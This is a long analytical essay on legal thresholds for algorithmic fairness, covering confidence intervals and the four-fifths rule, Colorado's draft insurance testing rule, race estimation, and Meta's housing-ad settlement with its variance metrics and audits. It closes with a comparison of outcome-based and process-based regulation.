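For the sifting tool, the standard error is √(1/22 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/200), or 0.217. The logarithm of 0.73 is about −0.31. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.74 and 0.12, which convert back to a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 1.12. So the tool might be selecting the second group at about half the rate of the first, or at a slightly higher rate.

The interval narrows as the number of applicants grows, if the two selection rates stay the same. The last two columns show which side would win under a minimum ratio of 0.8, assuming that the side with the burden of proof loses if it cannot prove its case.

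| Applicants | 95% interval | Regulator must prove the ratio is below 0.8 | Company must prove it is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 0.48 to 1.12 | Company wins | Regulator wins |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 0.64 to 0.84 | Company wins | Regulator wins |
| 20,000 and 10,000 | 0.70 to 0.77 | Regulator wins | Regulator wins |

In the middle row, with 3,000 applicants, the interval excludes 1, which is good evidence that the tool selects the groups at different rates. But the interval includes 0.8, so the regulator cannot show that the tool is below the threshold, nor can the company show that it is above. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, which the statute might not specify.

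Assigning the burden of proof to either side has drawbacks. If the regulator must prove a breach, a company with few applicants is nearly immune, and a company with many has a reason to split its results by job or branch. If the company must prove compliance, a small employer can fail even if its tool selects both groups at the same rate. An employer that selected 50 of 200 applicants from one group and 25 of 100 from the other would have a ratio of 1, but its confidence interval would start at 0.66. To show a ratio of at least 0.8 at the same selection rates, it would need roughly 700 and 350 applicants. A legislature could set a minimum sample size or let small employers pool their results with others who use the same product.

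It could also ignore the interval and apply the threshold to the observed ratio, which would put the tool in breach in all three rows. This makes sense if the law is about what happened to these applicants, because 22 out of 100 is a fact about them, not an estimate. It makes less sense if the law is about the tool's general tendency, because employers would sometimes breach it by bad luck.

The 95% level is a convention too. If the true ratio were exactly 0.8, a result as low as the middle row's would occur about 10% of the time. A scientist would usually call that inconclusive, but a court that considered only which side had the stronger evidence might find against the company.

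### Where thresholds come from

The four-fifths rule is a legal convention that employers and auditors already use, and a legislature that adopted it would not have to defend a new number. But the rule began as a signal for further inquiry, so it is not necessarily the right limit for a tool used on thousands of applicants.

Some thresholds are negotiated, such as the compliance metrics that Meta agreed with the US Justice Department for housing advertisements. A company that has agreed to a threshold can hardly claim later that meeting it is impossible, but it may have agreed because the threshold was easy to meet.

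A regulator can instead base the threshold on the best result anyone has achieved. After Gender Shades, Microsoft cut its error gap to 1.5 percentage points, so IBM would have had trouble arguing that a limit of five points was technically infeasible. This approach needs a realistic test of what is achievable. In one simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the programme's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance, and the best of the three new algorithms reached only 26.7%. A threshold based on the simulation would probably have been unattainable.

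The decisions of the people a system assists can be a poor baseline for judging it. Of the patients doctors enrolled in the health programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. The doctors had therefore corrected very little of the algorithm's bias. They had also seen its output, so their decisions were not independent of it.

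The remaining approach is to decide how much harm of each kind is tolerable. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender does between 2.6 and 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone. If this ratio is r, flagging a person is worthwhile when their chance of reoffending exceeds 1 / (1 + r). The cutoff is 28% at the low estimate and 6% at the high one. Both are well below the average reoffending rate for either group in the COMPAS data, so a court that took the estimates literally would rate most defendants high risk. Few people would accept that, which suggests the estimates put too little weight on the harm to people wrongly flagged. The calculation is still useful because lawmakers who use it have to state that weight openly.

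### Colorado's insurance test

Colorado has tried to write most of these choices into one rule. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. The outside data include credit scores, education, home ownership and social media habits. In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed a test for life insurers in *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*.

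Each year an insurer would compare its approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with its rate for white applicants. The comparison could control only for the type and size of the policy and for age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant difference (p-value below 0.05) of five percentage points or more would trigger further tests. In a parallel test for premiums, the trigger would be a price at least 5% above the average for all policies.

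Requiring both a significance test and a minimum gap is sensible, since a very large insurer could otherwise fail over a trivial difference. But the five-point trigger and the four-fifths rule can give opposite results. An insurer that approved 95% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants would reach Colorado's trigger, even though its impact ratio of 0.95 passes the four-fifths rule. One that approved 10% and 7% would not reach the trigger, even though its ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule. A gap in percentage points probably suits life insurance if most applicants get cover, but it would be a poor rule for a job offered to one applicant in twenty.

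Under the draft, the insurer also adds each year's data to all the earlier data since it began using the outside source. If the gap was eight points for three years and the insurer then eliminated it, the average over four equally busy years would still be six. If the gap was three points for three years and then rose to ten, the average would be less than five, and the insurer would need no further tests.

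The draft's weakest part is the test that follows the trigger. The insurer would build two statistical models of its decisions, one with estimated race and one without, and check whether the weight on any outside variable differed between them. A difference would suggest that the variable was partly standing in for race. The draft sets two careful thresholds for the earlier steps, but none for this one, which establishes a legal breach. It deems any variable that "exhibits a difference" unfairly discriminatory, however small the difference. In real data, almost every weight would change slightly when race was added to the model.

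Insurers would then have to take "reasonable steps" to remedy the problem and show by further testing that the remedy worked. Penalties for breaking the rule could include fines, orders to stop and the loss of a licence. The draft uses a numerical threshold to trigger these process duties, but it sets no outcome target for the gap that the insurer must achieve afterwards.

None of this is in force. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim and commented on the test's design, and the life insurers' trade association proposed its own version in June 2024. The state instead extended a separate rule on governance and record-keeping to car and health insurers (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). The amended rule took effect in October 2025 and requires insurers to remedy unfair discrimination that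 quantitative testing detects (Colorado Division of Insurance, *Notice of Adoption*). Because the testing standards did not exist, the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing any such testing in their reports for 2024 and 2025. In June 2026, nearly three years after the draft test, a further version of the bulletin extended the waiver to car and health insurers and kept it in place until the state adopts testing rules (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*).

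### Estimating race

One difficulty is that insurers often do not know an applicant's race. Obermeyer and colleagues could use the race patients had reported to the hospital. Colorado's draft relies on Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), a statistical method that estimates race and ethnicity from a person's names and address. *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, warns that this method introduces a significant error rate into the analysis.

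Errors of this kind usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, a true gap of six points. If one in five applicants the method labels Black is really white, and one in twenty it labels white is really Black, the measured approval rates are 85.2% and 89.7%, a gap of 4.5 points, which is below Colorado's trigger. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to approval, which may not hold. The method uses addresses, so it is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white areas, and their approval rates may differ from those of other Black applicants. The measured gap could then be too large or too small.

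A regulator could check the method of estimating race against a sample of people who have stated theirs, and adjust the threshold for the error it found. It could also require insurers to ask applicants their race, as American employers do for their selection records, although some applicants will refuse and others may distrust the reason for asking. Estimated race still seems good enough for deciding which insurers to examine more closely, but it is a less reliable basis for a fine when the result is near the threshold.

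### When a company can prepare for the test

Once a threshold has legal consequences, the company has a reason to arrange a good result. The impact ratio is especially vulnerable to this. In the small sample, accepting any two more people from the second group would bring the sifting tool up to the four-fifths threshold, whether or not they could do the job. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes equal selection rates as the easiest fairness measure for a platform to manipulate, because it depends only on the system's decisions and not on their accuracy for each group. The paper considers a platform that changes its answers to the auditor but leaves its service to ordinary users much the same.

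A company might also pass honestly and then change the system. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates how much freedom to do this remains after an audit with a limited number of questions. Many different systems could give the same answers to the few hundred cases an auditor checks. That freedom shrinks when the auditor asks more questions or allows a smaller gap, and it also depends on how unequal the groups are in size, but it never disappears. A certificate of fairness from a single audit is therefore weaker than it looks, even if the auditor made no mistakes.

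*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes an audit designed to make cheating risky rather than impossible. The auditor and the company both know a large set of possible test cases. The paper calculates the minimum number of answers an unfair company would have to alter to pass, and adds hidden checks that can expose altered answers. The more answers the company must alter, the more likely a check is to catch one. For example, if a company had to falsify 2% of its answers and the auditor could compare 100 randomly chosen answers with the live system, the auditor would have about an 87% chance of catching at least one false answer.

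Despite the study's title, its protocol does not prevent every form of manipulation. A company that knows the possible test cases can still adjust its behaviour on them. If the cases are unrepresentative, a pass is also weak evidence of how the system behaves in wider use. The study suggests cryptographic methods that would let an auditor run the company's model on private test cases after the company has committed to that model.

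A regulator can avoid some of this by judging a company on its real decisions, as Colorado's draft would. If the test uses every application, an insurer cannot show the state a fairer model than the one it used on its customers. The insurer could still leave out inconvenient records. The draft would require insurers to report how many applications they received, how many they tested, why they excluded the rest, and the name and version of each model. These reports would make omissions easier to spot, but only if someone other than the insurer could compare them with the underlying files.

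## From audit finding to numerical target: Meta's housing advertisements

Colorado's test for insurers is still a draft, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already had to meet numerical limits on how its algorithms treat different groups. Under a court settlement with the US Justice Department, the people who saw a housing advertisement had to resemble, in sex and estimated race, the people who could have seen it. The settlement came nearly six years after journalists first reported the problem.

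### Targeting and delivery

Two decisions determine who sees an ad on Facebook. In targeting, the advertiser chooses which users are eligible, such as adults living within 15 miles of a block of flats. In delivery, Meta's algorithms select which of those users see the ad, because the advertiser's budget rarely covers all of them.

Journalists first found discrimination in ad targeting, when ProPublica revealed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. A year later, according to National Mortgage Professional's *D.O.J. Settlement*, Facebook was still withholding ads from African Americans, Muslims, mothers of high-school pupils and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

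In 2019 Meta settled with civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance. It already prohibited advertisers from using its products to discriminate, as its *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) notes, but it then changed how it handled ads for housing, employment and credit. Since December 2019 American advertisers have had to label these ads, which removes many of their targeting options. Under the current limits, set out in Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, advertisers cannot choose an audience by sex or ZIP code, they generally cannot narrow it by age, and any location they pick must have a radius of at least 15 miles.

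These rules restricted advertisers but left delivery to the algorithms. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published the first audit method that could separate the effects of advertisers' choices from those of the algorithms, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The auditor buys a pair of ads with the same targeting and compares who sees each one. Because the advertiser's choices are the same for both, the comparison isolates the effect of the platform's algorithms. These audits found that delivery differed by sex and race. Later audits found possibly illegal differences in the delivery of job and education ads. A 2022 audit found that, despite the 2019 settlement, bias persisted in Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users similar to those an advertiser already had.

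Ad delivery can favour one group without anyone intending it. The system prioritises users who are predicted to respond to an ad, and Meta acknowledges that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see it, even when the advertiser cannot select by sex, age or ZIP code. A ban on discriminatory targeting options therefore could not solve the problem. The federal government also based its case on delivery, comparing the users who could have seen an ad with those who did.

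### The federal settlement

The Department of Housing and Urban Development opened a complaint against Meta on its own initiative, investigated, charged the company with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department, according to the Justice Department's case page. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the first federal lawsuit to challenge algorithmic bias under that Act.

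The lawsuit challenged Meta's ad targeting by protected traits, its tools for finding similar users, and its ad delivery algorithms. The Justice Department argued that Meta had intentionally classified users by protected traits and that its algorithms affected groups differently, which can be illegal even without intent. Meta settled the day the suit was filed, and the judge approved the agreement within a week, so no court ruled on whether the delivery algorithms had broken the law.

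Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of 2022, and to offer housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected traits. The settlement also required Meta to develop a new ad delivery system and agree with the government on compliance targets for it. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the settlement would end if the government judged the system insufficient.

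On 9 January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed on the numbers, and the judge endorsed the agreement that day. Meta had already built the system by then, so the negotiators did not have to guess whether a threshold was technically possible. But Meta presumably knew far more than the government about how much stricter a threshold the system could meet.

### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

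The agreement counts impressions. An impression is a single showing of an ad, so a user who sees the same ad three times accounts for three. For each ad and each group, Meta calculates two shares:

eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in the group over the past 30 days / impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users over the same period

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group / all impressions of this ad

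The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

(This is not the "variance" of ordinary statistics, which measures how widely data are spread.) Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for men and 50% for women, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%:

variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the ratio among eligible users. The formula halves the sum because each impression would otherwise count twice, once as a surplus for women and once as a shortfall for men. For race, the calculation covers African American, Hispanic and white users and a fourth group for everyone else. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, which produces the same kinds of error as Colorado's method.

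The eligible ratio measures each group's share of past impressions rather than its share of the people in the audience. If an audience contained 100 men who each saw 300 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 200, the eligible ratio would be 60% for men and 40% for women. An ad shown equally often to men and women would then have a variance of 0.1. This baseline therefore reflects how much each group uses the platform and whom other advertisers already reach. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a non-discrimination goal should not depend on past ad delivery.

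The baseline also takes the advertiser's targeting as given. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white area, an ad with zero variance will have a mostly white audience. The variance limit is therefore of little use without the separate rules on targeting.

The parties set limits of 10% and 5% on the variance. The 10% limit permits disparities that would fail the four-fifths rule. The ad in the example above meets the limit, even though men received impressions at two-thirds the rate of women, relative to their eligible ratios, which is an impact ratio of 0.67. The limit is weaker still for small groups. If a group had an eligible ratio of 10% and received no impressions, the variance could still be exactly 10%.

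### The required coverage

The agreement required Meta to keep a minimum share of housing ads, not every ad, within these limits over a four-month period. This share, called coverage, was measured for ads with at least 300 impressions, with separate requirements for those with more than 1,000. The required levels rose in stages during 2023.

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the government accepted, checked the results. The table combines its first (2023) and fifth (2024) reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

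| Impressions per ad | Variance limit | Required, early 2023 | Achieved, Jan–Apr 2023 | Required by end of 2023 | Achieved, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
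| More than 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta had to keep the variance by sex within 10% for 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and in mid-2024 it did so for 95.1%. For estimated race, the target was 81.0% and Meta reached 85.5%.

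Meta had to improve to meet the final requirements. It passed easily in early 2023, but none of its eight results from that period would have met the levels required by the end of the year. By mid-2024 it exceeded all of them by 3.4 to 8 percentage points. The agreement apparently had no mechanism for raising the requirements further once Meta had shown it could do better. The results also don't show how much of the coverage was due to the new system, since some housing ads would have stayed within the limits without it.

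### How Meta's system changes delivery

Meta called its system the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The settlement's coverage requirements are outcome targets because they specify the result and leave the engineering to Meta.

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads whose audiences include that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

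The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's algorithms generally set the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. If they predict that women will click on an ad more often than men, the ad's total value is higher for women and it wins more of the auctions to reach them.

While an ad runs, the VRS periodically measures its variance and multiplies its bids by a factor to reduce that variance. Suppose an ad has a bid of $2, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.01 for one user. Its total value is 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05, and it loses to a competitor at 0.055. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total value rises to 0.062 and the ad wins. The VRS can also lower bids for users whose group has already seen the ad too often. The component that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid does not receive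 anyone's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, and it learned from past data which adjustment tends to reduce the variance.

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) presents Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) as a way to make audiences more representative while protecting users' privacy. But advertisers do not learn how the VRS has changed their bids or what the change has cost them.

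### What Guidehouse could verify

Guidehouse was a contracted auditor, paid by Meta. Every four months, Meta sent it a file with a row for each housing ad, giving the impressions by group, the past impressions of the eligible audience, and Meta's calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage and compared the results with Meta's figures. In both reports, the difference was 0.0 percentage points on all eight measures.

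That agreement rules out an arithmetic error but not an error in the impression counts, because Guidehouse did not have the user-level records behind the totals. If Meta had miscounted or omitted impressions, Guidehouse could still have reproduced Meta's incorrect results. Guidehouse also ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

To test the calculation, Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads, had Meta process them, and compared Meta's output with its own. The test showed the effect of the random noise that Meta adds to its counts by race to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. The noise reduced the share of invented ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to an average of 32.9% over 30 runs, and the share within the 10% limit from 96.0% to 85.3%.

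On average, the noise made Meta look less compliant. It also made the figure for any single ad unreliable. One invented ad had a variance of 2.9% in one run and 26.3% in another. Coverage across many ads was much steadier, ranging from 30.1% to 35.0% at the 5% limit. A regulator could reasonably use such a measure to assess a whole platform, but not to prove that a particular landlord's ad had reached the wrong people.

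In 2024 Guidehouse identified two situations in which the noise could instead increase coverage, but neither affected its verdict. It also noted that some of Meta's samples of eligible users were too small, and that Meta left out some impressions when it did not know a user's sex or area. Even under the least favourable assumptions, the combined effect of the problems in the real data was smaller than the margin by which Meta had passed.

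Guidehouse carefully checked whether Meta met the agreed metrics, but its job did not include checking whether those metrics captured discrimination. For instance, it accepted Meta's method of assigning race because the method was common practice, although its own test showed that a different cut-off would change the coverage. Guidehouse's narrow access is harder to explain, because the Justice Department had announced that Meta must provide any information necessary to verify compliance and that the court would settle disputes about this. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, pointed out gaps in the compliance reports and called for audits fully independent of Meta.

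### An outside audit of the remedy

Imana and colleagues carried out such an audit using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same non-housing ad twice, once labeled as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Meta does not seem to object when advertisers label other kinds of ads as housing. A real housing ad wouldn't have worked, because Meta requires advertisers to label those and may reject any that lack the label.

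The researchers used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. The hair product and golf ads appealed to stereotypes of Black women and white men, so that any correction would be easy to see. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They tested each ad for both characteristics and ran each test three times with different audiences, making 36 paired experiments.

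Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report the area where each impression occurred. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the others, so that the location of an impression indicated the viewer's likely race.

The VRS reduced the variance. Without it, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads even without the VRS. If real housing ads behave similarly, Meta may have met much of its requirement for sex with little effort, and the requirement for race was the one that forced a change.

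The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. This is a weakness because the method partly assumes that the system works. The estimates were 42% for Black users and 58% for white users. A separate check of how many people on the researchers' lists Meta had matched to real accounts supports them, with shares of 43% and 57%. The improvement by race is also too large and consistent for this weakness to explain it.

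Across the 36 experiments, however, the mean reach (the number of different people who saw an ad) was 9.82% lower with the VRS, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher on average. These are largely two measures of the same effect, because the budget was fixed. Meta might argue that the results differed because the paired ads faced different competition, since the researchers used separate audiences to stop the two copies from bidding against each other. Repeating each experiment on three audiences reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Small ads that run for a day may also not be typical of longer campaigns, particularly as the VRS took a few hours to have an effect.

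The researchers then tested whether the VRS worked as well where no settlement required it. Meta had voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads, as Austin's page announced in October 2023. Without the VRS, 60–65% of the hair product ad's impressions went to Black users. The housing label reduced this to 43–44%, close to the estimated baseline, but the employment and credit labels reduced it only to 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. This comparison used one ad on three audiences, so it cannot establish how employment ads fare in general. Still, Meta ran the same kind of system for all three categories, and the correction was strongest for housing, the one with a binding threshold.

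### What the metrics permit

Imana and colleagues also identified three ways Meta could satisfy the metrics without giving more people access to housing ads. Their evidence that the terms allow this is much stronger than their evidence that Meta did so.

The metrics count impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women would each account for half the impressions, and with an even baseline the variance would be zero. The experiments did not show Meta doing anything like this. Reach fell, but the researchers attribute that to impressions becoming scarcer and more expensive, not to the system repeating ads to the same few people.

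Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. At the 10% limit for race, 19% of the larger ads may exceed the limit by any amount, and Meta could choose the largest of them. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used 32,867 political ads from Meta's public library, assuming that housing ads have a similar spread of sizes. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. If Meta instead chose 19% of ads at random, they would account for only about 19% of impressions. The 5% limit for race exempts 39% of ads, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of impressions.

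There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest advertisers. The Justice Department said the VRS would operate on all housing ads, so switching it off for big campaigns would contradict that description, although applying it less effectively to them might not. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. This is mildly reassuring, but an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, and coverage for the largest campaigns could be quite different. The $20 test ads don't show how the VRS treats those campaigns either.

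The metrics also permit levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, and each group's eligible ratio is 50%. Meta could reduce the variance from 10% to zero by giving men 100 of the impressions that would have gone to women. It could also reach zero by withholding 200 impressions from women, without showing the ad to men any more often.

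The experiments found direct evidence for only one gap, levelling down. The researchers ran six paired tests of the hair product ad, three by race and three by sex. In four, the VRS reduced reach in both groups. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching increase in the other's. This shows that levelling down happened with one unusual ad on a small budget, but not how often it happened to housing ads or that Meta intended it. A system that raises an ad's bids for some users on a fixed budget can easily end up buying fewer impressions overall.

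### How the terms could be repaired

Several of the fixes that Imana and colleagues propose follow directly from the gaps. They recommend calculating the variance from the number of people reached, which Meta already reports to advertisers. They would set separate coverage requirements for different sizes of ad, so that good results on small ads could not make up for bad ones on large ads. They also suggest that the reviewer compare the spending and impressions of ads that meet the limits with those of ads that don't. Guidehouse could have compared at least the impressions using the files it already received.

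Levelling down is harder to prevent. The researchers suggest requiring that the VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions, but checking this requires knowing how each ad would have run without the VRS, which nobody can observe directly. Meta could estimate the difference by leaving a random sample of ads uncorrected, though some housing ads would then run with the old bias. Another suggestion is to change how Meta calculates total value or prices so that Meta shares the cost of the correction with advertisers.

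To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, the researchers tried a cruder method. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the large majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and the researchers do not offer this as a finished solution. Housing advertisers could not easily split the budget themselves, because Meta's rules prevent them from selecting an audience by sex and they rarely know their audience's race. Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes, but an explicit budget for each race would probably attract more legal challenges today than in 2022. The test shows that a company can meet an outcome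 target in a needlessly expensive way, and that a regulator who checks only the target may not notice.

Ebadolahi would cover insurance, education and health care as well as housing, employment and credit. The explainer also criticises the VRS for ignoring disability, national origin and combinations of traits. The complaint alleged discrimination by disability, religion, national origin and family status, but the numerical limits cover only sex and estimated race. The limits would be difficult to extend to traits that Meta does not record and cannot readily estimate, and collecting data on them would create privacy risks.

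Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. In 2023 Austin, then Meta's vice president for civil rights, wrote that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving but that the company could not wait for consensus. That is a fair reason to adopt an imperfect metric, but not to keep it unchanged after others have found its faults.

### After court oversight

The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the Clearinghouse's record of the docket showed no order extending the oversight or ending it early. The oversight therefore probably ended on schedule, although neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced this.

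Public reporting stopped well before the oversight ended. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024, with an update that December. At one report every four months, about five more should have followed, but none seems to be public. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* has not changed since January 2025. Meta promised in December 2023 to post future reports on Austin's page, which has had no update since. The last published results describe ads that ran in August 2024.

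It is unclear whether the VRS still operates. Meta's rules for housing ads were still in place in May 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company policies, found the related help page online in late August. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log of changes for software developers, does not list the housing label as removed up to 5 November. But these pages cover the label and the limits on targeting, and do not mention the VRS. Meta could weaken or switch off the VRS while keeping the label, and advertisers would see no difference in their settings.

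Outside auditors could look for such a change by repeating the paired experiments. The experiments rely on Nielsen's market areas to infer race, but on 22 June 2026 Meta replaced those areas in its advertising reports with ones defined by another company, Comscore. Auditors would need to match voter records to the new areas before they could measure the variance by race again.

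## Should the law set outcomes or procedures?

The settlement with Meta set outcome targets. Most AI laws instead require companies to assess risks, keep records or commission audits, without specifying what results they must achieve. Regulators of factories, food and cars faced the same choice long before AI, and their experience gives some idea of when each approach works.

Specialists call regulation that sets outcome targets "performance-based". Its main rival for AI is management-based regulation, which makes each company analyse and manage its own risks. Coglianese and Crum (2025) describe the usual duties in *Leashes, not guardrails*. The company identifies in a written plan what could go wrong, adopts procedures to prevent it, monitors how they work and revises them. These duties concern process, but they demand more than record-keeping because the company has to work out what its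 risks are. A law can also prescribe the method directly, for example by requiring a particular filter on a chimney. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, points out that few real rules belong wholly to one type.

### The case for outcome targets

An outcome target directly regulates the result people care about. If the law only requires procedures, an employer can complete all the paperwork without changing its screening tool. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm that predicted costs could even have complied by filing an honest and careful validation. Only a limit on how much sicker Black patients could be than white patients with the same score would have made the algorithm unlawful.

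Outcome targets also leave companies free to choose their methods, which helps when the technology changes faster than the statute. Coglianese and Crum, who oppose fixed limits as the main way to regulate AI, give an example. A law that bans the use of race as a variable may fail to stop discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from ZIP codes. The ban may even prevent developers from checking for the problem. A limit on the gap in outcomes between racial groups applies whatever variable causes the gap, including ones the law's drafters didn't foresee.

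The third argument is that if the law sets a limit, an auditor's measurement is most of the evidence a regulator needs. This matters particularly for outside auditors, who usually see only what a system does. They can show that its error rate is above a limit, but can rarely show that a company's internal risk review was careless.

### The case for process duties

Coglianese and Crum mainly argue that AI varies too much for uniform limits. Regulation generalises, so it works best on a stable class of products that cause similar problems for known reasons. AI systems include film recommenders, cancer detectors and driverless cars, and people can use a single chatbot for many different tasks. To set limits, a regulator would need to know the right one for each use. Companies usually know far more about their systems than the regulator does, and management-based regulation makes them use that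 knowledge.

Some outcomes are also too rare to measure. If a system causes a harm with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a regulator needs that chance to be 0.05 or less, which takes about 3/p uses without a failure. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was safer. Strictly, the count would start again after every major software update. Nobody would want to wait for this kind of data on a harm such as a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help.

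Risk analysis can, in principle, identify such harms before they happen. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That is speculation, but a limit on deaths would have revealed the problem only after she was killed.

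The last argument is that companies game targets. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* compares this to schools that teach pupils to score well on tests instead of teaching the subject. Flexibility is the main advantage of an outcome target, but it also lets a company comply with the wording of the rule while harming the public.

Some evidence supports management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to identify and control where contamination could occur. They add that good results are never guaranteed, and that plans decay unless companies keep updating them. Researchers could tell that planning helped in both cases because someone was already measuring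 the pollution and counting the illnesses. Nobody keeps such records for many AI harms, so a planning law could fail for years without anyone noticing. Food companies also lose customers when their food makes people ill, whereas an employer may not notice any loss when its software rejects good applicants.

### Bottle caps and diesel engines

Child-resistant packaging is a performance standard that seems to have worked. Since the 1970s American law has required it for most prescription medicines, without specifying the design of the cap. Manufacturers give the package to panels of children aged about three and a half to four. At least 85% must fail to open it within five minutes, and 80% must still fail after an adult has shown them how. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that the rule had cut young children's deaths from prescription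 medicines by up to 45% from the level he would otherwise have expected. But in the 1980s another economist, W. Kip Viscusi, had found no clear benefit for aspirin and suspected that safer caps made parents careless.

The standard also required that adults be able to open the package, but the adult panels included nobody over 45. Many older people found the caps so difficult that they left them off. The Commission took two decades to correct this fault, switching in 1995 to panels of people aged 50 to 70.

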